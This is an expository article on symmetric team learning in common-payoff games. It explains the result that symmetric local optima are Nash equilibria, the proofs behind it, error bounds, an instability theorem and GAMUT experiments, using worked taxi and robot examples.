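# Local optima as global Nash equilibria in symmetric team learning

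## Teams that share a payoff and a strategy

Symmetric team learning trains several cooperating agents that all receive the same reward and run the same strategy. The designer improves one program in small steps until no small change raises the team's result, and every agent then runs that program. In 2022 five researchers proved that no single agent could then improve the team's result by acting differently from the rest, however large the change. The proof requires that the agents be interchangeable and that training has actually reached a point where no small change to the shared program helps.

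Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) published the proof in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The same group had presented the theorem in *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games* (2021), at a workshop on games, agents and incentives, with a running example of two children dividing the laundry and the washing up. CHAI (2021), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where three of the group's five members worked, announced the theorem as "a global guarantee for any gradient method" that finds a local optimum among symmetric strategies. A gradient method repeatedly adjusts a program's parameters in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, and most machine learning works this way.

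### Two taxis, three games

The ICML version replaces the children with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work, and each taxi chooses one of the two trips. This is a common-payoff game, or team game, which means that every player receives the same payoff at every outcome. The payoffs come in three versions.

| Auto's trip | Mobile's trip | (a) Different permits | (b) Identical taxis | (c) Large groups |
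|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| home | work | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| work | home | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| work | work | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A taxi can follow a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its actions. Since each taxi has two actions, its strategy is determined by the probability that it chooses work, p for Auto and q for Mobile. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. Because the taxis randomize independently, the expected payoff of a profile is the average of the four payoffs in a column, each weighted by the probability of that outcome. For instance, the outcome "Auto to work, Mobile home" has weight p(1−q).

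A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no single player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a team game each player's payoff is the team's, so this means that no member can raise the team's payoff by changing strategy alone. The change can be of any size, from a slight shift in probability to a completely different action. The definitions also cover games with many steps, where an "action" is a complete plan for what the player will do in every situation that might arise.

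In version (a), Auto has a permit for the work entrance only and Mobile has one for the home entrance only. The expected payoff is 1 + p − q, which rises with p and falls with q whatever the other taxi does. A gradient method therefore ends at p = 1 and q = 0, where Auto drives to work, Mobile drives home, and the team gets 2, the highest number in the column.

This best profile is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one member could raise the payoff alone, the changed profile would be better than the best one. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner made this point about teams in general in their 1972 book. Economists had studied teams since the 1950s, and Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. As early as 1962, Radner called a profile that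 meets the equilibrium condition "person-by-person maximal", as Ui (2008) recounts in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*. Radner also found conditions under which local reasoning is enough to find the best profile. The main one is that the team's payoff is concave in the members' actions, meaning roughly that the payoff surface is dome-shaped. In a team game with mixed strategies, the payoff is usually not concave, as version (b) will show.

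Marschak and Radner's observation helps only a designer who can find the best profile. In a small game, the designer can read through the payoff table and pick the largest number. But the table has one entry for every combination of actions, so thirty taxis choosing between two trips each need more than a billion entries, and a game tree grows just as fast with the number of moves. Describing large games more compactly does not remove the difficulty. John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that finding the best decision rule for a team is NP-hard in general, a result that *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* takes as its starting point. Even finding any equilibrium at all can be hard. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) studied network games in which each link joins two players with a common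 interest and each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from its links. They proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium in these games is as hard as any problem in the class CLS (continuous local search), which includes the search for points where gradient descent comes to rest. Computer scientists know no fast exact method for such problems and have good reasons to doubt that one exists.

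So in practice designers search locally. They often also require all agents to use the same strategy, which rules out many of the easy answers. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) note in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that the largest entry in a two-player payoff table is an equilibrium, but the players usually have to choose different actions to reach it.

Version (b) is the simplest case of this. Both taxis now hold both permits, and the team gets its best payoff, 2, when one drives home and the other drives to work. But if they run the same program and have nothing to tell them apart, then p = q and the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1−p). This is 1 when both always drive home or both always drive to work, and it peaks at p = 1/2, where each taxi in effect tosses a fair coin. They then split up only half the time, so the expected payoff is 1.5, well below the 2 they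 could get from an asymmetric profile.

Yet neither taxi can raise the team's expected payoff alone. That payoff is 1 + p + q − 2pq for any p and q, so when q = 1/2 it equals 1.5 whatever p is. If Mobile tosses a coin, the team's average is the same whether Auto drives home, drives to work or also tosses a coin. Both taxis tossing coins is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although they could still gain by changing together in opposite directions.

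In version (c) the groups are so large that each needs both taxis, and the team gets 1 if the taxis choose the same trip and 0 otherwise. With a shared program the expected payoff is p² + (1−p)², which is lowest at p = 1/2, where the earlier curve peaked. The team averages 0.5 there, compared with 1 if both taxis always drive home or always drive to work. As before, though, p = q = 1/2 is a Nash equilibrium, because when one taxi tosses a coin, the other cannot affect the average.

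Being an equilibrium is therefore only weak evidence that a strategy is good, and the converse of the theorem is false. A symmetric equilibrium can even minimize the payoff that the designer is trying to maximize, because the designer's payoff curve shows what happens when both taxis change strategy together, while the equilibrium condition considers only one taxi changing alone.

### Which players are interchangeable

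The theorem covers far more than pairs of identical taxis, so it needs a precise definition of which players are interchangeable. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of the players that leaves the payoffs unchanged. In a team game, this means that for every combination of actions, the common payoff stays the same if the players trade actions according to the relabelling. Swapping Auto and Mobile is a symmetry in versions (b) and (c), but not in version (a), where it turns "Auto to work, Mobile home", worth 2, into "Auto home, Mobile to work", worth 0.

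Given a set P of a game's symmetries, two players are in the same orbit if applying symmetries from P, repeatedly and in any order, can move one into the other's place. Every player belongs to exactly one orbit. If the only symmetry is the trivial one, which leaves everyone in place, each player is alone in an orbit, as in version (a). If every relabelling of the players is a symmetry, the game is totally symmetric and all players share one orbit. Most mixed teams lie in between. For example, a team of identical drones and identical trucks would typically have two orbits.

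A profile is symmetric, which Emmons and colleagues call P-invariant, if all players in the same orbit play the same strategy. Players in different orbits may play different ones. In version (a) every profile is symmetric, so the theorem applies there too, as a statement about ordinary local optima.

The designer can respect only some of a game's symmetries, and the choice affects what the team can achieve. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. A group of guests stands at each corner and can reach the butler there and the two at neighbouring corners. A group is worth 0 if it can get no drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 2 if it can get both. If all four butlers must play the same strategy, their best strategy is to hold food with probability √2 − 1, about 0.41, for an expected total of about 6.6. If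 the designer respects only the square's 180-degree rotation, opposite butlers must play the same strategy but neighbours may differ. One pair can then hold food and the other drink, for a total of 8, the maximum.

This game is totally symmetric, although the paper presents it as having rotational symmetry but not total symmetry. Each group reaches every butler except the one opposite, so the total depends only on how many of the four hold drink. The game has the intended symmetry if each group reaches only its own butler and the next one clockwise. Alternating drink and food around the square is then worth 8, while two drinks side by side followed by two foods are worth 5, so swapping two neighbouring butlers can change the total. Quarter-turns can still carry any butler to any corner, so all four share one orbit.

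These definitions relabel players but not actions. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider notion of symmetry that also relabels actions. Requiring a profile to respect these extra symmetries can lower the team's payoff. In version (c), "home" and "work" are interchangeable, so such a profile would have to give both trips equal probability, which is the worst shared strategy available. The narrower definition allows both taxis to drive to work.

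A symmetric local optimum is a symmetric profile that cannot be improved by any small change that keeps it symmetric. Formally, for some ε > 0, changing the probability of each action by at most ε never produces a symmetric profile with a higher expected payoff. In version (b), the coin toss is the only symmetric local optimum. In version (c), there are two, always home and always work, and the coin toss is no longer one.

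### One strategy, different behaviour

Agents that play the same strategy can act differently, because a strategy is a plan for responding to what an agent observes, and agents may observe different things.

Another example from the same paper has two robots arriving at a resource that only one of them can use. Each robot privately has either a high need for it, worth 6 to the team, or a low need, worth 4, with equal probability. Each can be cautious or aggressive. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource, and if both are, the resource is destroyed. The programmer does not know which robot will have which need, so the two are interchangeable when the plan is written. The best shared plan is to be cautious when the need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when it is high, so a robot with a high need sometimes takes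 precedence over one with a low need. This plan yields an average of 121/24, or about 5.04, compared with 5 if both are always cautious. The paper gives 4.28 because of an arithmetic error.

Trained systems depend on the same effect. *CocoRNA* (2026) uses cooperating agents to design RNA molecules, and in one variant all agents share a single set of network parameters but receive different observations. The vehicles in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) also share one network, and each vehicle's input includes its index number so that the vehicles can act differently.

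If each taxi in version (b) has an index number, a single network could encode the rule "number one drives to work, number two drives home" and earn them the full payoff of 2. If the numbers are fixed beforehand, the taxis share their parameters but play different strategies, so the profile is not symmetric in the sense defined above. If the numbers are drawn at random after the program is complete, both taxis share the rule as a plan, but the game is slightly different because it includes the draw. Whether a team is symmetric therefore depends on the game and the strategies its members play, and cannot be determined from shared code alone.

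Training has found a symmetric local optimum, which means only that no small change improves the common payoff when every member of an orbit makes it together. In a Nash equilibrium, no change of any size by one member acting alone can improve the payoff. The designer has tried none of these solo changes, because training adjusted only the shared program. In the conference talk on the paper, Emmons (2022) asked the audience how much one of N players could improve the common payoff by deviating alone. The choices were not at all, or by an amount that grows like √N, N or N².

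## Why a symmetric local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, and how far errors weaken this

Emmons and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.0.2) that in any common-payoff game with finitely many players and actions, and for any set P of the game's symmetries, every symmetric local optimum under P is a Nash equilibrium.

Without the symmetry requirement, the result would be almost immediate. If everyone else's strategy stays fixed, the team's expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities. So if switching completely to some action would raise the payoff by 0.5, switching with probability 0.01 would raise it by 0.005. If one player can raise the payoff with a large change alone, that player can also raise it with a small one, so the profile is not a local optimum.

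The symmetry requirement blocks this argument, because the designer of a shared program cannot make a small change to one agent alone. When Auto shifts towards "work", Mobile does too, and Mobile's shift might cancel the benefit of Auto's.

### A small switch by the whole orbit

The 2022 paper proves the result by contradiction. Suppose a symmetric profile is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some player could raise the payoff by changing only their own strategy. A mixture of actions never does better than its best action, so that player could also raise the payoff by switching to a single action, a. Let g be the gain from this switch.

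Now suppose that each of the k members of the player's orbit independently plays a with a small probability ε and otherwise acts as before. The new profile is still symmetric, and no action's probability has changed by more than ε. If the original profile is a local optimum, this change cannot increase the team's expected payoff.

With probability (1−ε)^k nobody switches, and the expected payoff is unchanged. With probability kε(1−ε)^(k−1) exactly one member switches, and the team gains g on average. The proof needs symmetry here to ensure that this average gain is the same whichever member switches. A symmetry of the game can move any member of the orbit into the first player's place without changing the payoff.

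In the remaining cases two or more members switch at once. The result may be very bad, but the probability is at most k(k−1)ε²/2. If ε is ten times smaller, a single switch is about ten times rarer and a multiple switch about a hundred times rarer. So for small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs the loss from multiple switches, however large that loss is when they happen. The payoff then rises, so the original profile was not a symmetric local optimum.

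Taxi game (b), where the team wants the taxis to split up, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the shared program chooses work with probability 0.2, for an expected payoff of 1.32. If one taxi switched to "work" for certain, the payoff would be 1.8, so g = 0.48. If both did, it would be 1. With ε = 0.1, the new payoff is

0.81 × 1.32 + 0.18 × 1.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.4032.

With ε = 0.9, the weights 0.81 and 0.01 are swapped and the payoff drops to about 1.15, because both taxis now usually switch. The argument therefore works only for small changes. If several players switching at once lowers the team's payoff by at most R, an ε well below 2g/((k−1)R) is small enough, and this threshold shrinks as the orbit grows.

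The one-switch term of the formula in the paper's appendix contains a slip in notation. It shows the player's new mixed strategy but should show the player choosing a with certainty, as in the 1.8 above.

### The slope of the team's payoff

Calculus gives a shorter proof. When several players each make a small change, the total effect is, to first order, the sum of the separate effects. If each of the k members moves towards action a with probability ε, each contributes εg, and the payoff rises by about kεg. Hence

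slope of the team's payoff towards a = k × (one member's gain from switching to a).

In the taxi example, the slope is 2 × 0.48 = 0.96, so a step of 0.1 should add about 0.096. It added 0.083, and the difference comes from the cases in which both taxis switch.

If any member could gain by deviating alone, the slope in that direction would be positive, and a small step by the whole orbit would improve the payoff. This is a second proof of the theorem, and it gives a stronger result because it only requires the profile to be a stationary point, meaning that no permitted direction raises the payoff to first order. Every local optimum is stationary, but so are some minima and saddle points.

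Among symmetric profiles, the Nash equilibria are exactly the stationary points, because the reasoning also works in reverse. In a Nash equilibrium no member gains from switching to any action, so the payoff has no positive slope as an orbit moves towards any action. Every permitted direction combines such moves, so none raises the payoff to first order.

This explains the odd equilibrium in taxi game (c), where the team wants both taxis on the same trip. The payoff p² + (1−p)² has slope 4p − 2, which is zero at p = 1/2. The coin toss is the worst shared strategy, but it is an equilibrium because the condition requires only that the payoff curve be flat there. Always home and always work are also equilibria, because every permitted change from either one lowers the payoff. In game (b) the slope is 2 − 4p, so the payoff rises as soon as the program starts to mix from either end, and the coin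 toss is the only symmetric equilibrium.

A designer who relies on the theorem therefore need not worry whether training stopped at a true local optimum or at a saddle point. Because the equilibrium property holds at both, the designer also cannot use it to distinguish them.

### How the choice of symmetries changes the equilibrium

The four robot butlers illustrate the slope formula and the role of P. As before, each group reaches three butlers, and is worth 1 if they hold only drink, 2 if they hold both drink and food, and 0 if they hold no drink. Each of the four butlers holds drink with the same probability p.

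Compared with holding nothing, a butler holding drink adds 2 to a group if the other two butlers in reach both hold food, which has probability (1−p)². A butler holding food adds 1 if the other two both hold drink, which has probability p². Since each butler serves three groups, its expected gain from holding drink rather than food is 3[2(1−p)² − p²]. The expected total for all four groups is 4[2 − 2(1−p)³ − p³], and its slope in p is 12[2(1−p)² − p²], four times the single butler's expected gain.

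Both expressions are zero at p = 2 − √2, the best shared strategy, so whatever a butler holds, it cannot raise the expected total above about 6.63 by changing only its own strategy.

If P contains only the half-turn, the best profile is the alternating one, which has a payoff of 8 and is also a Nash equilibrium. The theorem applies to both choices of P, but they lead to different equilibria with different payoffs.

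Under the smaller P, the first equilibrium is still symmetric, and it is still a Nash equilibrium because no player can raise the total by changing strategy alone. It is therefore still a stationary point, but it is no longer a local optimum. If one opposite pair raises its probability of drink by t and the other pair lowers it by t, the total rises by 4√2·t², or from about 6.63 to 6.68 when t = 0.1. Requiring fewer symmetries has turned the local maximum into a saddle point, which a gradient method can leave after a small perturbation.

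### Earlier and later versions

For two players, the link between equilibria and stationary points was known before the 2022 paper. If both players use the same mixed strategy x and A is the matrix of common payoffs, the expected payoff is xᵀAx. Its derivative with respect to the probability of action i is 2(Ax)ᵢ, where 2 is the size of the orbit and (Ax)ᵢ is what one player would earn by choosing i against x.

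Ghosh and Hollender attribute this equivalence to *Simple complexity from imitation games* by McLennan and Tourky (2010), who used it to show that various questions about equilibria are NP-hard. The equivalence may be older, since *On the tractability of Nash equilibrium* (2023) treats it as standard and cites a 1995 book by Jörgen Weibull for it.

William Sandholm's *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (1997) came close to the general case. Sandholm studied games with infinitely many players that have a potential, a single function whose slope with respect to the share of players choosing an action equals that action's payoff. The equilibria of such a game are exactly the points that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum of the potential. One of Sandholm's examples pairs players at random to play a coordination game with the same payoffs as taxi game (c). An even split between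 the two actions is an equilibrium of this example, although it minimizes the potential.

To apply Sandholm's result to finite teams, we can treat each orbit as a population, let the share of players who choose an action stand for its probability, and use the team's expected payoff as the potential. The potential's slopes are then one member's payoffs multiplied by the size of the orbit, which does not change which actions are best. Sandholm's result therefore implies the stationary-point version of the theorem for any number of players and orbits.

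Emmons and colleagues write that their result "appears to be novel" and cite Sandholm's article in the same sentence. They name research on a single decision-maker with imperfect memory as the closest precedent. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended that research to games with several players in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*. The claim is fair for the theorem, which covers finite teams with any set of player symmetries, and for its application to machine learning. However, the core mathematics already existed, in full for two players and in a different setting for larger teams.

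The 2022 paper conjectured that its results also hold for symmetries that relabel actions. Tewolde and colleagues have since proved the stationary-point result for this wider class. Their proof groups actions rather than players into orbits and averages the first-order conditions over each orbit.

The guarantee against lone changes therefore survives even in taxi game (c), where the extra symmetry leaves the team only the coin toss.

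### What small errors cost

The theorem assumes that all players receive exactly the same payoff, that the symmetries are exact, and that training has reached an exact local optimum. In practice, all three assumptions will usually fail slightly. The conclusion then weakens to an ε-Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

Errors in the payoffs are the easiest to handle. Suppose a designer finds a symmetric local optimum in a model of the game, and each player's true payoff differs from the model's common payoff by at most ε at every outcome. The difference might arise because the taxis are not quite identical, the players' preferences fluctuate, or the designer estimated the payoffs from data. In the model, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the real game, the player's payoff can be at most ε higher than in the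 model after such a change, and at most ε lower before it. The player can therefore gain at most 2ε, so the profile is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. This bound does not depend on the number of players.

This bound is also the best possible in general. If one player's change leaves the payoff in the model the same, but errors lower the current payoff by ε and raise the alternative by ε, the player gains exactly 2ε by changing.

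To account for errors in the strategies, we need a measure of how far apart two strategy profiles are. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It equals half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For strategy profiles, the outcomes are the combinations of actions the team might play.

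Suppose that a profile s lies within total variation distance δ of a symmetric local optimum s*, and that no payoff is larger than M in absolute value. Moving from s* to s changes the team's expected payoff by at most 2δM, because the probabilities change by at most 2δ in total. The same bound applies after one player deviates, since the other players' strategies have moved by no more than the whole profile has. At s*, no single player can raise the payoff by deviating. At s, the payoff from a deviation may be up to 2δM higher than at s*, and the profile's own payoff up to 2δM lower. A player can therefore gain at most 4δM by deviating from s, which Emmons and colleagues write as 4δ·max|u|.

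The paper's printed proof compares pairs of actions rather than whole profiles, and assumes that the player uses one of the two actions at the optimum. Comparing whole profiles removes this assumption, so the bound also holds when s gives some probability to actions that s* never uses.

Suppose both taxis in game (b) choose "work" with probability 0.52 instead of 0.5. The total variation distance between the two profiles is about 0.02, and the highest payoff is 2, so the bound is about 0.16. The true gain is only about 0.02, since a taxi that switches to "home" raises the payoff from 1.499 to 1.52. Part of the gap arises because the bound depends on where the payoff scale starts. Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff leaves the players' incentives unchanged but reduces M from 2 to 0.5, which lowers the bound to about 0.04.

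Team size matters more, because the distance δ refers to the team's joint behaviour, and the errors of individual members can accumulate. If ten players are each within 0.01 of their strategy at the optimum, the joint distance can be close to 0.1. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound is then 4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, a fifth of the payoff range. For a hundred such players, the bound can exceed 2, which is uninformative because no player could gain more than 2 anyway.

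Machine-learning researchers often measure the difference between two strategies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. The divergence of s from s* is the average, over outcomes drawn from s, of the logarithm of the outcome's probability under s divided by its probability under s*. It is zero only if the two strategies are identical, and swapping s and s* generally changes its value. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(ν/2) if the divergence in either direction is at most ν. Substituting this for δ gives a bound of 2√(2ν)·max|u|.

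This version can be better for larger teams. When players randomize independently, their divergences add up, so the bound grows with the square root of the team's size. If ten players should each choose heads with probability 0.5 but instead choose it with probability 0.51, each player's divergence is about 0.0002 and the total is about 0.002. The resulting bound is about 0.13, compared with 0.4 from adding up the ten distances.

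To use either bound, a designer has to know how close the trained profile is to an exact optimum. A payoff close to the optimum's is not a safe substitute. If the taxis in game (b) choose work with probability 0.45, the team's payoff is only 0.005 below its symmetric maximum, yet one taxi could add 0.055 by switching to work.

The slope of the team's payoff gives a more direct bound, because using it doesn't require knowing where the nearest optimum is. If the payoff rises at a rate of at most η when an orbit of k members shifts towards any action, then by the slope formula no member of that orbit can gain more than η/k by deviating alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove a related bound for their wider class of symmetries. If the first-order conditions hold with an error of at most δ in each player's own slopes, the profile is a 2δ-Nash equilibrium.

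The bounds for payoff errors and for total variation distance do not depend on symmetry. In the 2021 version of the paper, Emmons and colleagues call them "generic" results about Nash equilibria. The theorem shows that the local optimum is an equilibrium, and the same short calculations would apply to an equilibrium found in any other way. Like the theorem, the bounds limit only what one member can gain by acting alone, even when the errors are zero.

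## When several members change at once: the instability theorem and the experiments

In taxi game (b), where the team wants the taxis to split up, two taxis that both toss a coin average 1.5. Neither can raise this alone, but they can raise it together. If Auto chooses work with probability 1/2 + ε and Mobile with probability 1/2 − ε, the expected payoff is 1.5 + 2ε². At ε = 0.1 that is 1.52, and at ε = 1/2 the taxis always split up and earn 2. A change that two or more players make at once, possibly in different directions, is called a joint deviation.

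A shared program cannot make this move, because it shifts both probabilities the same way. If both rise by ε, the payoff falls to 1.5 − 2ε². The coin toss is therefore a saddle point of the full payoff surface, with a maximum along the line p = q and a minimum across it.

The rise and the fall are equal because the payoff is linear in each taxi's own probability. The surface has no curvature when only one taxi's probability changes, so its curvatures along any two perpendicular directions add up to zero. If it bends down when the two probabilities move in the same direction, it must bend up when they move in opposite directions. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) traces a similar argument about learning in games back to 1985. The paper also connects the stability of mixed equilibria to weak Pareto optimality, the condition that no joint change makes every player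 better off. The coin toss fails this condition because both taxis gain by splitting up.

Joint changes matter once the designer no longer controls the agents. The owners of the two taxis might each adjust their own vehicle, even if both care about the team's payoff. If Auto starts choosing work with probability 0.6, Mobile is no longer indifferent, because driving home now earns 1.6 and driving to work earns 1.4.

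### When a small joint change can help

Emmons and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.0.4) that in a non-degenerate common-payoff game, a symmetric local optimum is also a local optimum among all profiles if and only if it is deterministic, meaning no player randomizes. They call such an optimum stable.

A game is degenerate if at least one of its Nash equilibria is degenerate. A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if two or more players could each switch actions alone without changing the payoff. A mixed equilibrium is degenerate if every combination of actions the players might end up with gives the same payoff. The coin toss in game (b) is not degenerate, because some of its outcomes give a payoff of 1 and others give 2.

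At a deterministic, non-degenerate optimum, at most one player can switch alone without loss. Suppose several players each switch with a small probability ε. At least one of them would lose by switching alone, so the expected loss from lone switches is proportional to ε. Any gain requires at least two players to switch at once, which has a probability proportional to ε², so the losses outweigh the gains when ε is small enough.

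A game with ten robots shows how strong this effect can be. Each robot chooses a, b or c. The team gets 1 if all ten play a, 1 + δ for some small δ > 0 if exactly one plays b and the other nine play c, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all ten start by playing a, and then one robot shifts a probability of 0.01 to b while each of the others shifts 0.01 to c. All ten still play a with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and they reach the better outcome with probability 10⁻²⁰. The expected payoff drops by almost a tenth, even though every robot has moved towards a better profile.

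Robots with a shared strategy also cannot reliably reach the better outcome by mixing b and c. If each plays b with probability p and c otherwise, the probability that exactly one of the ten plays b is 10p(1−p)⁹, which is at most about 0.39. For small δ, "all play a" is therefore the best shared strategy, and it is stable, although a designer who could assign different roles would get 1 + δ.

The paper derives this stability from the theorem, but the game is degenerate. If all ten robots play b, the payoff is 0 and no robot can change that alone, so that profile is a degenerate equilibrium. The conclusion still holds because the argument for deterministic optima requires only the optimum to be non-degenerate.

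Another example shows why even that much is needed. Two players choose among a, b and c, with these payoffs:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | −10 | 1 + δ |
| **c** | 1 | 1 + δ | −10 |

For small δ, the best shared strategy is for both to play a, since players who share a mixture of b and c would often choose the same action and lose 10. But when one player plays a, the payoff is 1 whatever the other does, so a switch by one player alone doesn't change it. If the first player moves a probability ε to b and the second moves ε to c, the payoff rises by δε², so this optimum is unstable even though it is deterministic.

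For mixed optima, the proof uses the smallest group of players who can change the average payoff by jointly switching among the actions they already use. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who randomizes is indifferent among those actions, so one player switching alone doesn't change the average. Two or three players may also be too few. But if the equilibrium is non-degenerate, some group must be large enough, because otherwise every combination of the actions in use would give the same payoff.

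In the smallest such group, we fix suitable actions for all members but one. If the last member kept its own mixture, the average payoff would be unchanged, so if its actions now differ in payoff, at least one beats that average by some amount G. Each member then moves a probability ε to its chosen action. The average payoff rises by G if all of them switch at once and otherwise stays the same, so a group of size r raises the expected payoff by exactly Gεʳ. The printed proof lets the last member choose from all its actions, but it must choose one it already uses, because an unused action might lower the payoff when the others do not switch.

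In the taxi game r is 2, and the gain is small but easy to find, but in larger groups it can be much harder to find. Suppose four players each press a button or not, and the team gets 1 if an odd number press. The best shared strategy is to press with probability 1/2, which earns 0.5 on average. As long as one player does this, the other three cannot change the average payoff. If three players press with probability 0.6 and the fourth with probability 0.4, the average payoff rises by only 0.0008. The theorem classifies this optimum as unstable, like the one in the taxi game, but with small random errors the instability would take far longer to show.

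### How often the best shared strategy is mixed

The theorem reduces a question about stability to one about randomizing. Emmons and colleagues then measured randomizing using GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate test games. They used totally symmetric games, in which the payoff depends only on how many players choose each action. RandomGame draws each payoff uniformly between −100 and 100. CoordinationGame draws a payoff between 0 and 100 if all players choose the same action, and between −100 and 0 otherwise. In both classes, ties that would make a game degenerate have probability zero.

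The researchers generated 100 games of each type for every combination of two to five players and two to five actions, or 1,600 games per type. They ran two search methods on each game, ten times per method, from random starting points. One was sequential least squares programming (SLSQP), which repeatedly approximates the payoff surface near the current strategy with a quadratic and moves towards the quadratic's best point.

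The other was the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology in which each action's share grows or shrinks according to how it performs against the current average:

rate of change of s(a) = s(a) × [payoff from playing a − current average payoff].

Here s(a) is the probability of action a in the shared strategy. The bracketed term is one member's gain from switching to a, which is proportional to the slope of the team's payoff in that direction. The replicator dynamic therefore also moves toward higher team payoffs. Its success rates were within a few percentage points of SLSQP's. Since the true optimum was unknown, the best result of the twenty runs stood in for it.

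The table gives the results for RandomGames. Each range covers the four settings from two to five actions, and the middle column covers both search methods.

| Players | Best strategy found is mixed | A single run finds it | Average payoff drop after simultaneous responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36–50% | 64–93% | 56–65% |
| 3 | 38–60% | 46–81% | 71–74% |
| 4 | 42–46% | 34–76% | 74–83% |
| 5 | 45–49% | 30–70% | 77–90% |

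In 36% to 60% of RandomGames, the best shared strategy found was mixed and therefore unstable. In CoordinationGames the figure was zero, because only matching actions have a payoff above 0, so no mixture can beat the best matching outcome.

In the simplest setting, with two players and two actions, a RandomGame has three payoffs, one for each matching outcome and one for choosing differently. Mixing is best exactly when the payoff for choosing differently is the highest. Each of the three draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the true rate is one in three. The observed 36% in a sample of 100 is consistent with that. Samples of this size can easily be off by nine or ten percentage points, so most of the differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance.

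These rates come from small games with random payoffs in which everyone acts once, and none of the players was a neural network. How often real teams face unstable optima depends on whether their tasks reward members for acting alike or for dividing the work. The taxis in game (c) resemble a CoordinationGame, while those in game (b) have payoffs that make mixing best.

### When everyone responds to a tiny difference

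The last column of the table shows how much payoff a team can lose when its optimum is unstable. For each RandomGame with an unstable optimum, the researchers changed the payoffs by a vanishingly small amount, which could differ between players, choosing the change that would do the most damage. All the players then switched simultaneously to their own best responses. The team's original payoff fell by 56% to 90% on average.

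In game (b), for example, both taxis are indifferent between the trips, so a tiny bonus for driving to work makes each prefer it. If both switch, the payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. The 2ε bound still limits what either taxi can gain by switching alone, but the loss comes from both acting on the same small advantage.

Larger teams lost more, as one would expect, because they have more combinations of actions and the worst combination is likely to be worse. The percentages depend on where the payoff scale starts. The taxis lose a third of their payoff, but if every outcome paid 10 more, the same mistake would lower their payoff by only about 4%. The test assumes the worst possible perturbation and perfectly simultaneous responses, so it shows how large a failure could be, not how likely one is.

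The same instability can help the team when members respond more slowly. If Auto switches to work before Mobile responds, Mobile drives home and the team earns 2. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) proves that in almost every game with identical payoffs, and from almost every starting point, players who continuously move towards their best responses end at a deterministic equilibrium. In taxi game (b), the exceptions are the starting points with p = q, the only ones a shared program allows.

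### Where a single run stops

Even among shared strategies, a local search may not find the best one. The 2021 version of the paper describes a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. The team gets 0 if nobody chooses 1, 1 if exactly two do, and −1 if one or three do. The best shared strategy is for everyone to choose 0. Emmons and colleagues use the game to show that the best shared strategy can be stable and still give the team less than the best asymmetric profile, which gives 1.

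The game has a second symmetric local optimum. If each player chooses 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is −3p + 9p² − 7p³, which has another peak at p = (3 + √2)/7, or about 0.63, where the payoff is about −0.07. A gradient method that starts below p ≈ 0.23 moves to 0, the better strategy, but from any higher starting point it ends at 0.63. This happens about 77% of the time if the starting point is uniformly random. By the first theorem, this second optimum is a Nash equilibrium, although the team could do better by having everyone choose 0.

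In the GAMUT experiments, a single run found the best known solution between 24% and 93% of the time. The success rate was highest in RandomGames with two players and two actions and lowest in CoordinationGames with five of each. In a CoordinationGame, every action gives a local optimum, because once all players choose it, anyone who switches alone turns a positive payoff into a negative one. Single runs succeeded 51% to 59% of the time with two actions and 24% to 33% with five. Picking an action at random would succeed 50% and 20% of the time, respectively, so the search was only slightly better than chance at choosing among these optima.

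Restarting helped a great deal. The best of ten runs of either method matched the best known solution in at least 87% of games in every setting. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the best known solution came from the same twenty runs, all of which could have missed a better strategy. Larger problems may also have far more local optima than ten restarts can cover.

The problem remains without the symmetry requirement. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) gives an example in which ordinary gradient descent often converges to Nash equilibria with much lower welfare than the best equilibrium. Team games are a special case of potential games.

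### Finding the best strategy and finding any equilibrium

These failures have a counterpart in complexity theory. Emmons and colleagues proved in the 2021 version that deciding whether any symmetric profile reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, even with two players. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows polynomially with its size.

An older theorem by Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus shows why the problem is hard. Suppose two players each name a person in a social network, and the team gets 1 if they name two different people who know each other. The best shared strategy is to choose at random from the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If that group has m members, the expected payoff is 1 − 1/m. Finding the best shared strategy therefore also gives the size of the largest such group, and computing that size is NP-hard.

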